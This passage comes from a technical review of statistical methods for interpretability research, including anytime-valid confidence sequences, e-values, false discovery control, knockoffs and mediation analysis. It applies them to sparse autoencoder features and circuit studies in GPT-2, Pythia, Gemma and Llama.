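These Hoeffding-type intervals allow for the largest possible variance of a score between 0 and 1. Interpretability scores often vary much less. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes a confidence sequence that gives narrower intervals when the variance is lower.

Take a candidate value m for the true mean. A gambler starts with a capital of K₀(m) = 1 and bets on each score before seeing it, so that

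Kₙ(m) = Kₙ₋₁(m) × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)).

The bet λₙ is positive if the gambler expects scores above m and negative if the gambler expects them below m. It can depend on all earlier scores but not on Yₙ. If m is the true mean, Yₙ − m averages zero given the past, so each factor averages 1 and no strategy makes money on average. If m is wrong, a sensible strategy makes the capital grow exponentially.

A result called Ville's inequality limits how often a gambler gets rich in a fair game:

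P(Kₙ(m) ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ, if m is the true mean.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, and let q be the probability that this happens. The game is fair, so the average capital when play stops is at most 1 under any stopping rule. Capital is never negative, so this average is also at least q/δ. Hence q ≤ δ.

The researcher plays one such game for every m between 0 and 1, and excludes m once the capital in its game reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 95% guarantee. The values that remain form a confidence sequence. The game for the true mean is fair, so its capital has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, which would exclude the true mean, at any point in the run.

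Suppose a pruned network agrees with the original on every sample, and the researcher wants to exclude a disagreement rate of 10%. Asiaee limits bets to between −1/2 and 1/2. With m = 0.10 and λ = −1/2, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1 − ½(0 − 0.10) = 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 samples. The error-spending interval needs 889 samples even with perfect agreement. A larger bet of λ = −1/0.9 could finish after 29 samples, but a single disagreement would permanently reduce the capital to zero.

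In CIF, the bets start at zero, and after each score an automatic rule adjusts them in the direction that would have made more money. A poor betting rule makes the intervals wide but doesn't invalidate them. The scores don't have to be independent, as long as each has mean θ given everything that came before. That condition fails if the researcher adds a harder template halfway through because the results look too good, since the later scores then have a different mean.

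The gambler's capital is an e-process. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and an e-process is a running series of e-values that keeps this property at any stopping time. If the claim is that a circuit recovers more than 90% of the behaviour, the null hypothesis is θ ≤ 0.90. The gambler plays against m = 0.90 and bets only on high scores. If the true mean is below 0.90, the game is unfavourable to the gambler, so the capital is still an e-process. Reaching a capital of 20 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level, even if the capital later falls.

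Ramdas and colleagues also show that e-values from successive studies can be multiplied. Suppose one group stops with an e-value of 8, and a second group is encouraged to test the same circuit on new prompts and gets 5. The combined e-value is 40. The second group's decision depended on the first result, which would complicate most ways of combining p-values. The product of the e-values is still valid because, under the null hypothesis, the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the first result was. If two e-values come from the same prompts, averaging them is valid but multiplying them generally isn't.

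This freedom makes the threshold of 1/δ somewhat conservative. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds for researchers who commit to a maximum sample size. They can still stop early, but may lose the guarantee if they continue past the maximum.

### Sampling towards suspected failures

A researcher who has seen a few failures will want to look for more. If she samples suspicious interventions more often and takes a plain average, she overstates the failure rate. CIF corrects for this with importance weights.

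Let Π(i) be the declared probability of intervention i. At each step, the researcher can construct any other distribution q̃ from past results, and she samples from the mixture

q(i) = (1 − α)Π(i) + αq̃(i),

where α is the mixing rate (it has nothing to do with the error rate). She multiplies the resulting score by the weight w(i) = Π(i)/q(i). Since q(i) is at least (1 − α)Π(i), no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α). The average weighted score is

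Σ q(i) × (Π(i)/q(i)) × E[Y | i] = Σ Π(i) × E[Y | i] = θ.

The sampling probabilities cancel, so the estimand is unchanged however q̃ shifts during the run.

Suppose 90% of the declared interventions fail 2% of the time, and the other 10%, the fragile group, fail 30% of the time, for an overall rate of 4.8%. With α = 0.3 and q̃ concentrated on the fragile group, 37% of samples come from that group and the unweighted failure rate is 12.4%. Weights of 0.27 for the fragile group and 1.43 for the rest bring the average back to 4.8%.

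The researcher must know the sampling probabilities and choose q̃ before seeing the current score. Without the mixture, a rarely sampled intervention could have an enormous weight. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that clipping large weights stabilises the estimate but introduces a bias that the researcher must then account for. The mixture keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α), so clipping is unnecessary.

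Asiaee's theorem allows the interventions to adapt but still requires random inputs. Testing one head with a fixed type of patch involves only one intervention, so there is nothing to adapt. The researcher may prefer to sample difficult prompts more often. She could do this by treating each sentence template as a group, because the same weighting works for groups of inputs with known probabilities. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* covers this case.

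### Results on MNIST and the IOI task

Asiaee first tested CIF on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. Four methods reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to as few as 32. Each test took two images, swapped a random subset of the remaining units between them, and checked whether the reduced and original networks made the same prediction. Fidelity is the share of tests on which the two networks agreed.

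When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, no reduced network came close to 90% fidelity. The best of the 12 in the main comparison, which kept the 256 units with the most variable activations, scored 0.689 on 5,000 samples, with an error-spending half-width of 0.046. At a 10% chance, the same network scored 0.990, so a claim about fidelity has to include the swap probability.

The second experiment patched sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with up to 2,000 samples per set, and measured clipped recovery. The table gives the number of samples taken before the lower confidence limit reached a threshold. The MNIST rows use the 10% swap probability. "Merged units" is a method that replaces groups of units with linear combinations of other units.

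| Evaluation | Estimate | Threshold | Error spending | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 most variable units | 0.990 | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| MNIST, 256 most variable units | 0.990 | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
| MNIST, 256 merged units | 0.984 | 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| MNIST, 256 merged units | 0.984 | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |
| IOI, 3 heads | 0.964 | 0.90 | over 2,000 | 110 |
| IOI, 3 heads | 0.964 | 0.95 | over 2,000 | 840 |
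| IOI, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
| IOI, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.95 | over 2,000 | 357 |

Asiaee concludes that betting needs 10 to 30 times fewer samples. The 64 samples in the first row are close to the minimum of 62 in the earlier example, and the network with nothing removed also needed 64. But some of the reduction reflects the wide baseline. With perfect agreement, Howard and colleagues' formula would give a half-width of 0.10 after about 415 samples instead of 889. This would lower the advantage of betting from about 14 times to between six and seven.

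The type of interval can also affect whether the data support a difference between two methods. Asiaee compared merging units with removing random ones on the same samples and found a fidelity difference of 0.033 at the 50% swap probability. The error-spending interval had a half-width of 0.067 and included zero, while the betting interval had a half-width of 0.016 and excluded it.

On the IOI task, the estimates for all five sets of heads lay between 0.959 and 0.972. At 2,000 samples, the error-spending half-widths were about 0.070, too wide to distinguish any of the sets. The betting half-widths were about 0.005, narrow enough to separate the seven-head set (0.959) from the 13-head set (0.972), but not to separate the sets of nine, 11 and 13 heads (0.970, 0.971 and 0.972) from one another. Comparing these three sets on the same prompts might separate them, since the differences between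 their scores could vary much less than the scores themselves.

Asiaee also checked coverage on MNIST by inspecting the interval after every ten samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting sequence contained the true value at the stopping point 96.6% of the time, and the error-spending sequence contained it in every run.

The case for adaptive sampling is weaker. Asiaee compared random sampling with a sampler that learned which units were associated with failures, using five random seeds for each. Random sampling took a median of 88 samples to show that a poor network's fidelity was below 0.70, and the learning sampler took 118. To show that a good network's fidelity was at least 0.90, random sampling took 1,217 and the learning sampler 3,800. Asiaee calls the learning sampler competitive at finding failures, and it beat random sampling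 on three of the five seeds, but its median was worse on both tasks.

The weights account for some of the samples needed to certify a good network. At α = 0.3, CIF divides the weighted scores by 1.43 to keep them between 0 and 1, so each agreement in the earlier example would multiply the capital by only 1.035. Even a run with no disagreements would then need 88 samples instead of 62. Adaptive sampling still makes sense for a researcher who wants to collect and study failures while reporting an unbiased average.

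### Components chosen from the evaluation data

CIF's basic guarantee applies to one estimand specified in advance, so it does not cover a component chosen from the same evaluation data. Asiaee states that uncorrected intervals are optimistic when someone scans many candidates and selects the best. A confidence sequence for one head controls the error from monitoring that head over time, but not the error from choosing it among 144 heads.

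Asiaee recommends correcting for the search or labelling the intervals as optimistic. With the Bonferroni correction, the capital for each head must reach 144/0.05 = 2,880 instead of 20. Because capital grows exponentially, the number of samples needed rises much less than this threshold. In the example where capital grows by 5% per sample, it rises from 62 to 164, or to 275 for 32,000 sparse autoencoder features. Every candidate needs these samples, however, so the total number of model runs still grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

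The researcher can save some of those runs by dropping weak candidates early. With the correction, there is at least a 95% probability that all 144 confidence sequences contain their true values throughout. She can therefore discard a head as soon as its upper limit falls below another head's lower limit. If only one head is left, she can claim with 95% confidence that it has the largest true score. Two heads with nearly equal scores may take a very long time to separate.

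A study that reports many components can use a weaker correction than Bonferroni. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) proposes a procedure called e-BY, which gives each interval an error rate of δR/N when the researcher selects R of N candidates. The procedure limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, and it allows for adaptive sampling and early stopping. If the researcher selects only one head, the error rate is the same as Bonferroni's. Asiaee suggests replacing Bonferroni with e-BH, a false discovery method based on e-values, but leaves this for future work.

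The less demanding option is again to choose the head on discovery prompts and test it on new ones. The researcher must reset the capital to 1 before the new prompts, because the search favoured heads whose capital had grown by luck. The threshold is then 20 again, and the researcher can check the results after every prompt.

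## Controlling false discoveries among thousands of features

Suppose a researcher tests all 32,000 features of a sparse autoencoder at the 5% level, and none of them affects the behaviour. About 1,600 will pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive (the familywise error rate) at or below 5% by requiring each feature to reach a p-value of about 0.0000016 or less. That is sensible for a claim about one feature, but harsh for a researcher who wants 100 candidates to study further and wouldn't mind if a few were wrong.

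The false discovery rate (FDR) suits her better. Let R be the number of features she reports and F the number of those that have no effect. The false discovery proportion is F/R, or 0 if she reports none, and the FDR is the average of this proportion over repeated studies. If no feature has an effect, the proportion is 1 whenever she reports any features, so keeping the FDR at or below 5% means she has at most a 5% chance of reporting any.

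### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate (FDR) in 1995, together with a procedure that controls it. The researcher sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/K, and reports the first k features. The table shows ten features with α = 0.05.

| Rank k | p-value | Cut-off kα/K | At or below cut-off? |
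|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 to 10 | 0.18 and above | 0.035 to 0.050 | no |

The largest k that passes is 5, so she reports the first five features, even though the fourth missed its own cut-off. She would report only the first with a Bonferroni correction, and six with no correction.

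To see where the cut-offs come from, suppose the procedure reports 100 of 32,000 features. Its cut-off is then 100 × 0.05/32,000, or about 0.00016. Even if none of the 32,000 features had an effect, only about five p-values would fall below this cut-off, or 5% of the 100 reported. This argument treats the cut-off as fixed, but it depends on the data, so a full proof needs some assumption about how the p-values depend on one another.

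Ramdas and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for FDR control. Either the p-values of the null features are independent of each other and of the rest, or all the p-values satisfy a form of positive dependence called PRDS. Roughly, PRDS means that a larger p-value for one null feature makes larger p-values for the others at least as likely. Without such a condition, the FDR can exceed its nominal level by a factor of up to about ln K (*Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values*, 2025). The exact bound is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, or about 11 for 32,000 features, so a nominal 5% could become 55%. Dividing α by this sum restores the guarantee but greatly reduces power.

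It is not obvious which condition applies to SAE features. One-sided tests on normal estimates satisfy PRDS if no correlation is negative, but competition between features may make some correlations negative. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only a fixed number of features active at a time, so one feature's activation can prevent another's. The factor of 11 requires a contrived joint distribution, and ordinary correlations usually do much less harm. They can still concentrate the false discoveries in a few studies, so a procedure with an FDR of 5% might produce no false discoveries in 19 studies and only false discoveries in the twentieth.

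The procedure also needs valid p-values, and many scores used to rank features are not p-values. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a score that divides a token's frequency when the feature fires by its overall frequency. No multiple-testing procedure can correct a ranking based on this ratio, because it doesn't reflect how many occurrences support it. If a feature fires at 10 of 10,000 positions, including every occurrence of a rare token, the ratio is 1,000 whether that token occurs once or ten times, although one occurrence is far weaker evidence.

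### Intervals for the features on the list

FDR control limits the expected proportion of false discoveries among the selected features. It doesn't make the ordinary 95% interval for each feature valid, because selection favors overestimated effects (the winner's curse). With 100 features selected from 32,000, the two-sided cut-off is 3.78 standard errors. If a feature with a true effect of 2 standard errors passes, its estimate averages 4.2, and its ordinary interval contains the true effect only a third of the time.

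As a remedy, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed in 2005 to control the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values. To keep this rate at or below α after selecting R of K features, the researcher gives each interval an error rate of Rα/K instead of α. (The e-BY procedure described earlier uses the same formula for intervals built from e-values.) In the example, each interval has a nominal level of 99.98% and a half-width of 3.78 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval and 4.80 for Bonferroni. The guarantee again assumes independence or suitable positive dependence.

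The adjustment widens the intervals but does not correct the inflated estimates. If the researcher selected features with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and two-sided tests at the same α, every selected estimate is at least 3.78 standard errors from zero, so no adjusted interval has zero in its interior. A selected feature with no effect is therefore almost certain to have an interval that excludes its true effect of zero. Controlling the false coverage rate limits how many such features there are on average, but gives no guarantee for any one of them. For a claim about a named feature, the researcher still needs held-out prompts or a conditional interval.

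### Knockoffs

In a regression with thousands of correlated features, valid p-values may not exist. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduces model-X knockoffs, a method that avoids p-values by comparing each feature with a synthetic one. For each feature Xⱼ, the null hypothesis is that the outcome Y is independent of Xⱼ given all the other features, meaning that Xⱼ adds no information about Y beyond what they provide.

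The researcher first generates a synthetic copy of each feature, called its knockoff. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoffs must also carry no information about Y beyond what the real features carry, which the researcher can ensure by generating them without using Y.

She then fits a model that predicts Y from the real features and the knockoffs together. If Zⱼ is the importance of feature j in this model, for example its regression coefficient, and Z̃ⱼ is the importance of its knockoff, the test statistic is

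Wⱼ = |Zⱼ| − |Z̃ⱼ|.

This statistic is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses its sign. For a null feature, the swap doesn't change the distribution of the data, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W ≤ −t is therefore an estimate, if anything too high, of how many null features have W ≥ t. The knockoff+ rule uses this to choose the smallest threshold t among the observed sizes of W for which

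(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and reports every feature with W ≥ t. If 60 features have W ≥ 0.2 and five have W ≤ −0.2, the ratio is 6/60, which is just low enough for an FDR of 10%. The added 1 makes the guarantee exact in finite samples.

All of this requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues say that they "merely shift the burden of knowledge". The usual regression model makes strong assumptions about Y given the features and few about the features themselves, while theirs does the opposite. They consider this reasonable when researchers control the features or have plenty of data without outcomes. Language models seem to meet the second condition, since anyone can record activations on almost unlimited text. But SAE activations are zero most of the time and depend on each other in complicated ways, so their distribution is hard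 to write down even with a great deal of text. Candès and colleagues call their evidence on estimated distributions preliminary.

The conditional null hypothesis is awkward for sparse autoencoders, which often spread one concept over several similar features. If two features are exact copies, neither adds information once the other is known, so both are null even if ablating either one would change the network's output.

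### A knockoff test of sentiment features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, generated a knockoff for each, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. At a target FDR of 10%, the knockoff+ rule retained 129 of the 512 features (25%).

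The paper concludes that about a quarter of highly active features encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlation. The second half of that doesn't follow. A feature can miss the threshold because its association is weak, or because a near-duplicate already supplies the same information. The 512 features are also only 1.6% of the dictionary, chosen for being active, so the 25% can't be extended to the remainder. (Choosing them by activity was legitimate, because it didn't use the labels.)

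Enkhbayar claims finite-sample FDR control regardless of the underlying distribution, with no assumption of normality, but draws the knockoffs from a multivariate normal distribution with an estimated covariance matrix. These knockoffs match only the real features' means and, approximately, their covariances. One of the retained features is active on 5.2% of inputs and zero on the rest, while its knockoff is a continuous variable that is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The two columns are easy to tell apart, so the swap condition fails. Enkhbayar qualifies the claim in the abstract, where the guarantee holds under the standard model-X assumptions and the study is described as using a Gaussian surrogate for the features' distribution.

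It is hard to say how much this raises the FDR. Matching covariances probably helps, because the logistic regression is linear in the features. But if a null feature fires together with an informative one in a way that covariances don't capture, the null feature can score higher than its knockoff more than half the time. In the study, 332 of the 512 statistics were positive. Real associations with sentiment would produce that excess, but poor knockoffs could too. One could measure the effect on the FDR by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from 50 known features, and counting how many of the retained features are not among those 50.

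Other figures in the paper are weaker evidence than they look. The average statistic among retained features was 5.4 times the average absolute statistic among rejected ones. Enkhbayar takes this as validation, but the features were retained because their statistics were large. Retaining the top quarter of pure noise drawn from a normal distribution gives a ratio of about 2. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences used to fit it. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative statistics as a sign of misleading features, although null features are expected to produce negative values by chance, and the method uses those values to estimate the number of false positives.

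Even with perfect knockoffs, the test would establish only a conditional association, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. The outcome was the human label, so the analysis didn't use the model's output. A feature could track sentiment perfectly without the model using it, and Guo and colleagues show that association scores don't in general determine the effect of an intervention. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an example from the IOI task, where a feature that responds to "the keys" seemed to explain GPT-2 small's errors until an ablation ruled out the simplest causal explanation.

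### False discovery control with e-values

Researchers can test causal effects directly with ablation results, but these results depend on each other in unknown ways because all the features belong to one network and usually share prompts. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced the e-BH procedure, which controls the false discovery rate under any dependence. For a target rate α, the researcher sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(kα), and reports the first k features.

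The proof, given in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022), takes a few lines. Suppose the procedure reports R features. Each has an e-value e of at least K/(αR), which rearranges to 1/R ≤ αe/K. A reported null feature adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, which is therefore at most αe/K. An unreported one adds 0, which is also at most αe/K. The false discovery proportion is thus never more than α/K times the sum of the null features' e-values. Each of these averages at most 1, so with K₀ null features

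FDR ≤ αK₀/K ≤ α.

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages no matter how the terms depend on each other, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence. It also covers any smaller list of S features whose e-values are all at least K/(Sα), as Ramdas and colleagues point out, whereas no comparable result holds for p-values. A researcher using e-values can therefore drop features she finds uninteresting after seeing the results, provided the remaining ones meet this higher threshold.

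*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) notes that e-BH still controls the FDR when the e-values come from e-processes that the researcher stops whenever she likes.

Using e-values reduces power. With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,780, and six discoveries need at least 297 each. The reciprocal of 297 is 0.0034, the same as the sixth Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off, but an e-value of 297 is harder to reach than a p-value of 0.0034. For a normal estimate with known variance and a bet of fixed size, even the best possible bet, chosen with hindsight, reaches 297 only if the estimate is at least 3.4 standard errors above zero, while a one-sided p-value of 0.0034 requires 2.7. Reaching the e-value threshold therefore takes about 55% more prompts.

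*Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) shows that the knockoff procedure is equivalent to e-BH with particular e-values. Each selected feature gets K divided by one plus the number of features whose statistics are at or below −t, and every other feature gets 0. These are "relaxed" e-values in the terminology of *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), since only their expected sum over the null features has to be at most K. A researcher can therefore generate knockoffs many times, average each feature's e-values and apply e-BH once. Enkhbayar used one random seed, so another draw could have retained a somewhat different set of features. Averaging reduces that variation, but it doesn't correct knockoffs generated from the wrong distribution.

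### Six features on the IOI task

Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, combined e-BH with interventions. For each candidate feature, Khera compared the network's output with and without ablation and built an e-process from these pairs. On a synthetic task with a known answer, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs at α = 0.05, and it found features with larger effects more often. A false discovery proportion of zero is well below what the target allows, which is typical of a conservative procedure.

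On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered six of 89 candidate features, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task. Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit recovered none from the same data.

The knockoff+ rule may be a simpler explanation for the empty list than a failed Gaussian fit or interventions finding features that associations miss. Its numerator is never below 1, so at q = 0.05 it selects either no features or at least 20. If exactly six of the 89 features mattered and the knockoffs were perfect, selecting any would require at least 14 null features above the threshold and none at or below the matching negative value, which is about as likely as 14 heads in a row. If Khera applied knockoff+ at the same 5% level, an empty list was almost inevitable for a signal of this size.

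In that case, the contrast would show only that one rule can return a short list and the other can't. Enkhbayar's study wasn't affected by this limit, because at q = 0.1 the minimum is ten features and there were 129. Running knockoffs at q = 0.2, where the minimum is five, would be more informative about the Gaussian fit. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to p-values from the same paired ablations would isolate the effect of using e-values. The two methods would still test different hypotheses in either comparison, since ablation tests for a causal effect and knockoffs test for a conditional association.

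The guarantee for the six features also depends on how the 89 were chosen. If a search picked them by association on other prompts, K = 89 is correct. If it picked them by their ablation effects on the same prompts, the e-values are inflated and K should count every feature the search examined. Public autoencoders for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features per layer, and with that many candidates, each of six discoveries would need an e-value of about 82,000.

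Khera calls the tested property causal necessity, a term that readers may take too literally. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated features of GPT-2 small that fire for particular names on the IOI task and measured the effect on held-out prompts. The features contributed to the right answer, but the model still got 98% of prompts right with 15 of them ablated at once. Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect shows that a feature contributes, but not that the model needs it.

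### Single-token features across layers and dictionaries

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this kind. It tested whether removing a feature that responds to one word lowers the model's logit for that word. The test covered every available layer in seven combinations of a language model and an SAE family (a set of sparse autoencoders trained by the same method).

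For the ablation tests, they identified single-token features by how closely each feature's output direction matched one word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. This selection used no ablation results, so it introduced no winner's curse. They then subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and recorded the average change in the word's logit. For each feature, they drew five random controls from the same autoencoder, with average activations within a factor of two of the feature's own and measured at the same positions. They compared the single-token features with the controls in each layer using a one-sided rank test, and applied one Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 208 layers.

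| Model | SAE family | Layers passing | Median change in logit | Median for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
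| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

Of the 208 layers, 178 passed. An FDR of 5% allows about nine false discoveries among the 178 on average, but it gives no error rate for individual features because each discovery is a layer. A layer can pass even if many of its features do nothing. In the Llama model, 88% of the 2,872 single-token features lowered their word's logit when ablated, and 70% changed it by more than 0.1.

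The correction was very lenient because so many layers passed. The cut-off was 178 × 0.05/208, or 0.043, barely stricter than the uncorrected 0.05. With a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00024, only 14 of the 26 GemmaScope layers in Gemma-2-2B would have passed. Pooling all 208 tests also let more layers pass in the weakest combination, GemmaScope on Gemma-3-1B. Nine of its 26 layers passed, but the two with p-values of 0.022 and 0.037 would have failed if the researchers had corrected those 26 layers separately. Both analyses are valid, but the pooled one controls the FDR over the whole collection, and false discoveries may be concentrated in the combination with the least signal.

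Significance is also a poor guide to effect size here. In six of the seven combinations, the median change is below 0.03 logits. A drop of 0.0024 logits lowers the odds of the word by about 0.24% if the other logits stay the same. The averages in some layers are much larger, reaching −1.8 in layer 1 of the Llama model.

The random controls had almost no effect on the words' logits, as one would expect if most of the controls were inactive at the positions tested, since subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. A larger effect from the ablation would then show only that it lowers the logit, not that it does so more than a comparable disturbance would. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* acknowledges a similar weakness in one of its own comparisons, where the artificial features kept so little of the originals' association with their concepts that the comparison tested little.

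Cho and colleagues also ran a harder test on nine layers, using as controls the features whose output directions were next closest to the word's embedding. The single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more than the controls did in eight of the nine layers. In layer 1 of the Llama model, however, the single-token features lowered it by 1.91 on average and the controls by 1.32, even though the controls were far less aligned with the word. Much of the effect in that layer is therefore not specific to single-token features.

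The size of an effect can also depend on which autoencoder the feature comes from. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, both GemmaScope and BatchTopK have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Ablating the GemmaScope feature lowers the token's logit by 0.38, while ablating the BatchTopK feature lowers it by 2.72. The network is the same in both cases, so a discovery about "the feature for this word" is a claim about one autoencoder.

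## Regression-based mediation analysis with many mediators

Geneticists face a search problem much like the one in interpretability, but with thousands of genes instead of attention heads. They can't set a gene's activity in a patient's brain to a chosen value, so they record each person's disease status, gene activity and outcome, and estimate indirect effects by regression. Much of the statistical theory for testing many mediators at once comes from work on such data.

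*CHIMA* (Osarfo, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for genes that carry the effect of Parkinson's disease on the mix of cell types in the brain. Its data covered 58,929 genes from 352 cases and 164 controls, more than 100 genes per sample.

### The product of two paths

The standard model has one equation for each mediator and one for the outcome:

Mⱼ = αⱼX + uⱼ

Y = β₁M₁ + … + βₚMₚ + γX + ε

X is the exposure (here, having the disease), Mⱼ is the activity of gene j, Y is the outcome, and uⱼ and ε are random errors. In this section αⱼ is a path coefficient, not an error rate. Raising X by one unit raises Mⱼ by αⱼ, and each unit of Mⱼ raises Y by βⱼ if the other mediators stay fixed. The indirect effect through gene j is therefore αⱼβⱼ. The total effect is the sum of these products plus the direct effect γ.

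In *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects*, Shi, Chen and Wang (2026) point out that products with opposite signs can cancel, so a test of the sum can miss mediators that matter. In *High-dimensional Many-to-many-to-many Mediation Analysis*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) extend the model to several exposures and outcomes. Their study of Alzheimer's disease includes 688 genetic variants, 202 brain regions and 11 outcomes, which give about 1.5 million separate products.

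A patching experiment fits the same notation. X is 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, Mⱼ is component j's activation reduced to a single number, and Y is the logit difference. If the network were linear and its components didn't affect each other, αⱼβⱼ would equal the natural indirect effect.

### The composite null hypothesis

A gene isn't a mediator if the disease doesn't change its activity (αⱼ = 0), if its activity doesn't affect the outcome (βⱼ = 0), or both. The null hypothesis αⱼβⱼ = 0 is called composite because it covers all three cases. The usual test (the joint significance or MaxP test) computes a p-value for each of the two effects and keeps the larger one. This is valid because at least one effect is zero under the null hypothesis. The p-value for that effect is below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and the larger of the two p-values can't be below 0.05 more often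 than that.

If both paths are zero and the two tests are independent, a gene passes only when both p-values fall below 0.05 by chance, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Among 50,000 such genes, about 125 would pass, instead of the roughly 2,500 that a 5% test allows. The test is much stricter than the researcher intended, so it misses more real mediators. If she has an 80% chance of detecting each path of a real mediator, she detects both only 64% of the time.

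In genomics, most candidates probably have neither path. Osarfo and colleagues describe an earlier method, HIMA2, that uses this to recover power by comparing each gene's larger p-value with a mixture of the possible null cases. Suppose that 98% of null genes have neither path and 2% have exactly one, which the test always detects. At a threshold t, the average false-positive rate is 0.98t² + 0.02t. This reaches 5% at t = 0.216, so the researcher can accept any gene whose larger p-value is below 0.216. But a null gene with one real path then passes 21.6% of the time. Because the 5% rate is an average over all null genes, it offers little protection for a claim about a particular gene.

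Almost any change to the prompt alters almost every activation, so αⱼ is rarely zero. Testing αⱼβⱼ = 0 then amounts to testing βⱼ = 0, and the joint test is no longer overly conservative for the most part. The composite null matters more when a researcher makes a two-part claim, such as that a feature responds to a change of name and that it affects the answer. If she tests the parts separately, the p-value for the whole claim is the larger of the two.

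### Screening, the lasso and debiasing

Each αⱼ is easy to estimate, since its regression has only one predictor. The βⱼ are harder to estimate. With more mediators than samples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the outcome perfectly, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

Researchers usually begin by screening, which means ranking the mediators by a score that is quick to compute and keeping a shortlist. A common score is each mediator's correlation with the outcome, which can be misleading when mediators are correlated. Suppose three mediators have variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 0.85, and the outcome is M₁ − 0.85M₂ plus noise. The covariance of M₂ with the outcome is 0.85 − 0.85 = 0, so screening would discard M₂ even though it has a large effect. M₃ has no effect, but its covariance is 0.85 − 0.85² ≈ 0.13, so it ranks higher than M₂.

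The lasso is a regression that handles many predictors by penalising large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients b that minimise

(1/2n) ‖Y − Zb‖² + λ Σ|bⱼ|,

where the columns of Z are the predictors, n is the number of samples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With uncorrelated predictors of variance 1, the lasso moves each ordinary estimate towards zero by λ and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. At λ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.25 becomes 0.15 and one of 0.08 becomes 0.

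A researcher can't test these estimates by dividing them by a standard error, because they are biased towards zero and many are exactly zero, so they don't follow a normal distribution across repeated studies. Refitting the surviving predictors by least squares removes the shrinkage, but the researcher is then testing the predictors on the same data used to select them.

The debiased lasso adds a correction. If β̂ is the lasso estimate, the corrected estimate is

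β̂ᵈ = β̂ + (1/n) Ω Zᵀ(Y − Zβ̂).

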